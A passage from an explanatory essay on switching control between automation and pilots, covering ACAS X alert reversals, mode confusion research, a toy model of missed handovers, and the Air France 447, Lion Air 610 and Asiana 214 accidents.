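The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter. After nine rounds of changes over fifteen months, ACAS X compared with TCAS as follows.

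| | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | −59% |
| Reversals | −65% |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% |
| Corrective climb and descend alerts | −28% |
| Strengthened alerts | +6% |

(The text of the paper gives 68% for reversals. It also gives both 50% and 59% for the fall in all alerts, so these figures are best read as approximate.)

Reversals fell by a factor of about 15 from the first version to the last, but not only because of the higher penalties. Many early reversals followed an instruction to cross the other aircraft's altitude, and the team also adjusted the penalties so that the system gave fewer of these instructions.

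In ACAS X, strengthened alerts replace some of the other changes in advice that TCAS makes. TCAS often begins with a demanding climb or descent and then relaxes it, which it did more than 9,200 times in the simulations. ACAS X relaxed a climb or descent to a level-off only 14 times. It tends to begin with the mildest advice that should be safe and to strengthen it if the gap between the aircraft keeps closing. It also tends to alert later. In one example, TCAS issued instructions to descend, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X alerted slightly later and issued only an instruction to level off, which the pilots already intended to do.

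These results come from computer replays of more than 100,000 encounters that TCAS recorded near busy American airports and, for the collision risk, from millions of artificial encounters. A standard model simulated the pilots' responses, so the replays measure how often the advice changes but not whether a real crew would understand a reversal and follow it in time.

An infinite penalty forbids a switch that the finite penalties in the theory would only discourage. After one reversal, the direction of the advice is fixed for the rest of the encounter, as if latched. Holland and colleagues regarded a reversal as acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred into danger after the first alert. If it does so a second time, the system can still strengthen its advice or tell the pilots to level off, but it cannot reverse the advice again.

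## Accident investigations: repeated switching and mode confusion

Accident investigations, unlike computer replays, can draw on recordings of what real pilots said and did. These recordings sometimes point to *mode confusion*, in which the operator believes the automation is in one state when it is in another.

A pilot who acts on the wrong belief makes a *mode error*. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, this happens only when the user has lost track of the current mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes. Any system that trades control with a person meets the second condition. On the invented approach, pulling the stick raises the nose while the pilot has authority and does nothing while the controller has it.

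### Changes that nobody commands

Pilots lose track of the mode most easily when it changes by itself. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline about the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route and holds chosen speeds and altitudes. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. The pilots also described particular incidents, and 28 of their reports concerned mode changes nobody had commanded.

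The most common of these begins when a pilot selects a rate of climb or descent. If that rate takes the airspeed outside its permitted range, the system abandons the selected rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. The aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate, although nobody has touched the controls. The pilot may have to combine information from several displays, often at a busy moment, to notice the change and work out its effects. A pilot who misses the change will keep planning the descent around the old rate.

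A speed threshold on the same aircraft also determines whether the pilot or the autothrottle controls the engines during take-off. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers automatically, and below 64 knots it advances them to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back to abandon the take-off but leaves the autothrottle on, it pushes them forward again. At 64 knots and above, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

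Only 15% of the pilots answered the survey, and those who had experienced a surprise were probably more likely to reply, so the 28 reports can't show how often such surprises occur. But Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. Keeping track of uncommanded changes was among the most common difficulties in the last sessions, after the crews had mastered the basics. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they blame designers who add modes without helping pilots keep track of them. Cockpits have changed since then, but automation surprises are still a problem in aviation, according to an article by Barshi that cites work from 2024.

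### How missed switches add up

Chatter gives a pilot many chances to miss a change of control. A toy model shows how quickly the errors accumulate. Suppose the cockpit clicks at every handover, and the pilot keeps track of who has control only by noticing the clicks. The pilot starts out knowing who has control and misses each click independently with probability m.

A second missed click cancels the first, so the belief is wrong whenever the number of misses is odd. Let w(n) be the chance of a wrong belief after n handovers. The belief is wrong if it was wrong before and the pilot noticed the last click, or if it was right before and the pilot missed it:

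w(n) = (1 − m)·w(n − 1) + m·(1 − w(n − 1)).

Starting from w(0) = 0, this gives

w(n) = (1 − (1 − 2m)^n)/2.

With m = 0.05, the chance that the pilot is wrong about the mode is 5% after one handover, 33% after ten, and 36% after the twelve in the invented approach. With more handovers it levels off at 50%, when the pilot's belief is no better than a guess.

A click tells the pilot only that something has changed. If a voice instead names whoever now has control, each announcement that the pilot hears corrects any earlier mistake. The belief is then wrong only if the pilot missed the last announcement and was right before it, so

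w(n) = m·(1 − w(n − 1)).

This settles at m/(1 + m), or 4.8%, however many handovers there are. To match that over ten handovers with clicks, the pilot could miss at most one click in 200.

Reading a display that clearly shows who has control resets the error in the same way. A pilot who hears clicks and also reads such a display after every fourth handover is wrong no more than about 17% of the time.

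But a display helps only if its reading is still correct when the pilot acts on it. Suppose a pilot on the invented approach reads a perfect display and acts half a second later. There are 17 steps between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds at which the pilot could look. For 9 of them, the other side is in control by the time the pilot acts. Only switching less often can solve this, since the display is already perfect.

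The model leaves out clues from the aircraft, such as a stick that has no effect. It also assumes that misses are independent, whereas a busy pilot may miss several handovers in a row. The percentages therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what would happen in a real cockpit.

### Air France 447: guidance that came and went

Three aircraft accidents show parts of this mechanism, but none of the aircraft had a learned controller that deferred according to a score. Different kinds of things also switched: *guidance*, which suggests what the pilot should do; a *warning*, which draws attention to a danger; and *trim authority*, the power to reset the aircraft's balance in pitch. Only trim authority is control of the aircraft, so only its switching counts as a handover. The accidents also can't show how often such switching ends in an accident, because investigators rarely study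 the flights on which crews coped with it.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the pilot flying took over.

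The *flight directors* are crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to pitch and roll the aircraft to follow the selected guidance. The bars repeatedly disappeared and returned, although nobody switched them off. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the flight recorder could not store their behaviour, so BEA had to reconstruct it. The table lists when at least one pilot would have seen the bars.

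| Time | Bars | Vertical guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Visible | Hold the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:08–2:10:17 | Hidden | – |
| 2:10:17–2:10:21 | Visible | Capture the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:21–2:10:26 | Hidden | – |
| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Visible | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:36–2:10:42 | Hidden | – |
| 2:10:42–2:10:43 | Visible | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:43–2:10:47 | Hidden | – |
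| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Visible | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

In 39 seconds the bars disappeared and came back four times, and the guidance changed from holding an altitude to climbing. The crew never called out the new modes.

Once the autopilot and the automatic thrust had disconnected, they stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. The flight director bars had no such latch and came back by themselves whenever the system again had the readings it needed. BEA concluded that this difference in design probably played a role in the accident.

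The investigators think it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars without taking in the change of mode, perhaps believing they would keep the aircraft at its cruise altitude. This is mode confusion, and *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists misidentifying the current mode as one of its main sources. AIN's headline goes further than BEA's "likely". The bars also can't have started the climb, because the pilot pulled the nose up in the first seconds, before they indicated any climb. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight directors off, but the crew didn't apply it.

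The stall warning also started and stopped repeatedly. It sounds when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is so large that the wing is close to losing its lift. The warning sounded twice briefly in the first seconds, then for 54 seconds from 2:10:51. It then stopped, although the aircraft was fully stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. By then the angle of attack was above 40° and the recorded speeds had become invalid.

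About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again, and the stall warning came back. Anyone judging by the sound alone would have thought that pushing the nose down had caused the stall.

BEA found that these starts and stops "certainly contributed" to the confusion of the captain, who had returned from his rest just before the long warning ended. Treating them as an example of chatter is an inference, though. The warning went silent because the system had no valid reading, not because a noisy reading hovered near a threshold, so a hysteresis band would not have kept it on. A latch could have, by holding the warning until a valid reading showed a safe angle.

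The interruptions were only one reason the pilots ignored the stall warning. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings and found that nearly every crew that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. On Air France 447, another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and the pilots may not have distinguished the stall warning from it.

The quickest exchange of control on this flight was between the two pilots. At 2:11:37 the pilot not flying took control with his own sidestick, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. On this aircraft, one pilot can't easily see the other's stick inputs. The BEA could not explain why the pilot flying took control back, but regarded it as a sign that the division of tasks had broken down.

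### Lion Air 610: nose down, nose up, nose down

On Lion Air flight 610, software and pilots repeatedly moved the same control surface in opposite directions. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

The software was MCAS, which could lower the nose by turning the *horizontal stabilizer*, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's trim. It was supposed to act when the angle of attack was too high. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

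The faulty sensor read too high, so MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilots trimmed it back up, but this did not correct the sensor's reading, so MCAS trimmed the nose down again. BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, describes the same potential for repeated nose-down commands after one sensor wrongly reads high.

The reading was stuck high, so this differs from both kinds of chatter described earlier. Noise did not carry the reading back and forth across a threshold, and the pilots' actions did not bring it down. A hysteresis band would not have helped, because the reading would never have reached the lower threshold. A pause after each pilot input would only have set the interval between activations.

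Errors can also build up when each correction is incomplete. For illustration, suppose that each activation trims the nose down by 2 units and each correction restores 1.5. After eight rounds the aircraft is 4 units out of trim, twice as far as a single activation would take it. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four successive activations in the crash of another 737 MAX, which the crew found harder and eventually impossible to oppose.

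KNKT treated the repeated MCAS activations as part of the problem. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing's safety assessment followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. It quotes KNKT's conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations", had turned out to be incorrect.

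Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610* remarks that the event looks like a simple case of unwanted nose-down trim, easily corrected with opposite trim. That may be true of one activation, but a designer who tests only the first will miss the work of opposing it repeatedly and the chance that a pilot eventually applies too little opposite trim.

KNKT also criticized the reliance on one sensor and the lack of information for pilots, so we can't tell from the accident how much harm the repetition did by itself. The crew's confusion was more basic than the confusion in the toy model, because a pilot can't keep track of who has authority over the trim without knowing that a second controller exists.

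A latch suits this cycle best of the remedies discussed so far. It would let MCAS act once, then leave the trim to the pilots as soon as they opposed it, much like the latch suggested for the robot whose program kept taking control from its operator. However, a pilot who wrongly opposed MCAS during a real approach to a stall would lose its protection.

### Asiana 214: one missed change

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 shows that mode confusion doesn't require rapid switching. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

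Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the proper descent path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. The autopilot was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. According to the NTSB, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

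The autothrottle changed mode twice. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* notes that selecting flight level change had already moved it from controlling speed to controlling thrust. But the later change to HOLD left the speed uncontrolled, because the autothrottle would no longer correct it and the pilots weren't watching it closely enough.

AIN's *Asiana 214* suggests that the monitoring pilot missed the selection of flight level change because he was probably waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further. It also describes a missed chance to recover. Asiana's procedures called for switching both flight directors off at the same time, which would have reset the autothrottle so that it could control the speed again.

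The NTSB's finding of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, includes the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the badly managed descent, poor monitoring of the airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The NTSB named the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described adequately, as one contributing factor that made a mode error more likely.

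All three pilots missed the change to HOLD, which can happen even if each pilot rarely misses such changes. If each misses 5% of changes independently, all three will miss the same one once in 8,000 changes. Airliners make millions of approaches, so this will happen now and then, and investigators will hear about it when it ends in a crash. The pilots' misses were probably not independent, because a difficult approach occupies everyone in the cockpit at once, and this makes a shared miss more likely. The accident shows that one missed change can be enough, but we can't estimate m from it.

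### When switching less makes things worse

The HOLD mode behaved much like a latch, since the autothrottle would have stayed in it until something reset it. Any latch or dwell time is dangerous if it keeps control with the wrong party, whether human or machine.

Pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey met this problem in a milder form. Six reports described an approach mode that the crew couldn't switch off when they needed to. In one of them, the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway when an air traffic controller told the pilots to stop descending and turn left. They tried the modes for holding an altitude and following a heading, but neither replaced the approach mode. They finally turned off all the automatic flight systems, at a fairly low altitude and under time pressure.

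On Air France 447, the autopilot latched off and left the pilots in control for more than four minutes. BEA simulated the first part of that period without the pilot's stick inputs. The simulated aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little, so for those seconds the aircraft would have held its altitude better with nobody pulling on the stick. The airspeed on the left-hand display was valid again after 29 seconds. These findings seem to favour an autopilot that takes control back by itself.

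But for most of those 29 seconds the computers couldn't determine which speed reading was reliable. By the time all three displayed speeds agreed, about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was slow and steeply nose-up, and the stall warning was sounding. An autopilot that resumed then would have had to recover from a stall, a much harder task than cruising. The latch was therefore a reasonable precaution against a controller with bad data, even though the pilot it left in control was failing.

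Reducing the number of handovers also does little good if pilots are likely to miss the few that remain. In the toy model, one handover that the pilot misses 40% of the time leaves a wrong belief 40% of the time, which is worse than the 33% after ten clicks with m = 0.05. With a voice that names whoever has control, ten handovers leave a wrong belief only about 5% of the time. (They would still be useless to the pilot if each spell lasted 0.3 seconds.)

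A long spell also gives a mistake about who has control more time to do harm. When control changes hands every few seconds, the next announcement may soon correct it, but a pilot who misses the only announcement of a latch that lasts until touchdown may be wrong for the whole descent. Voluntary handovers reduce this risk because people are likely to remember a switch they made themselves. After an automatic handover, the display has to keep showing who has control so that a pilot who missed the announcement can still find out. The moving mark on Garmin's bank scale does this for the system's corrective force.
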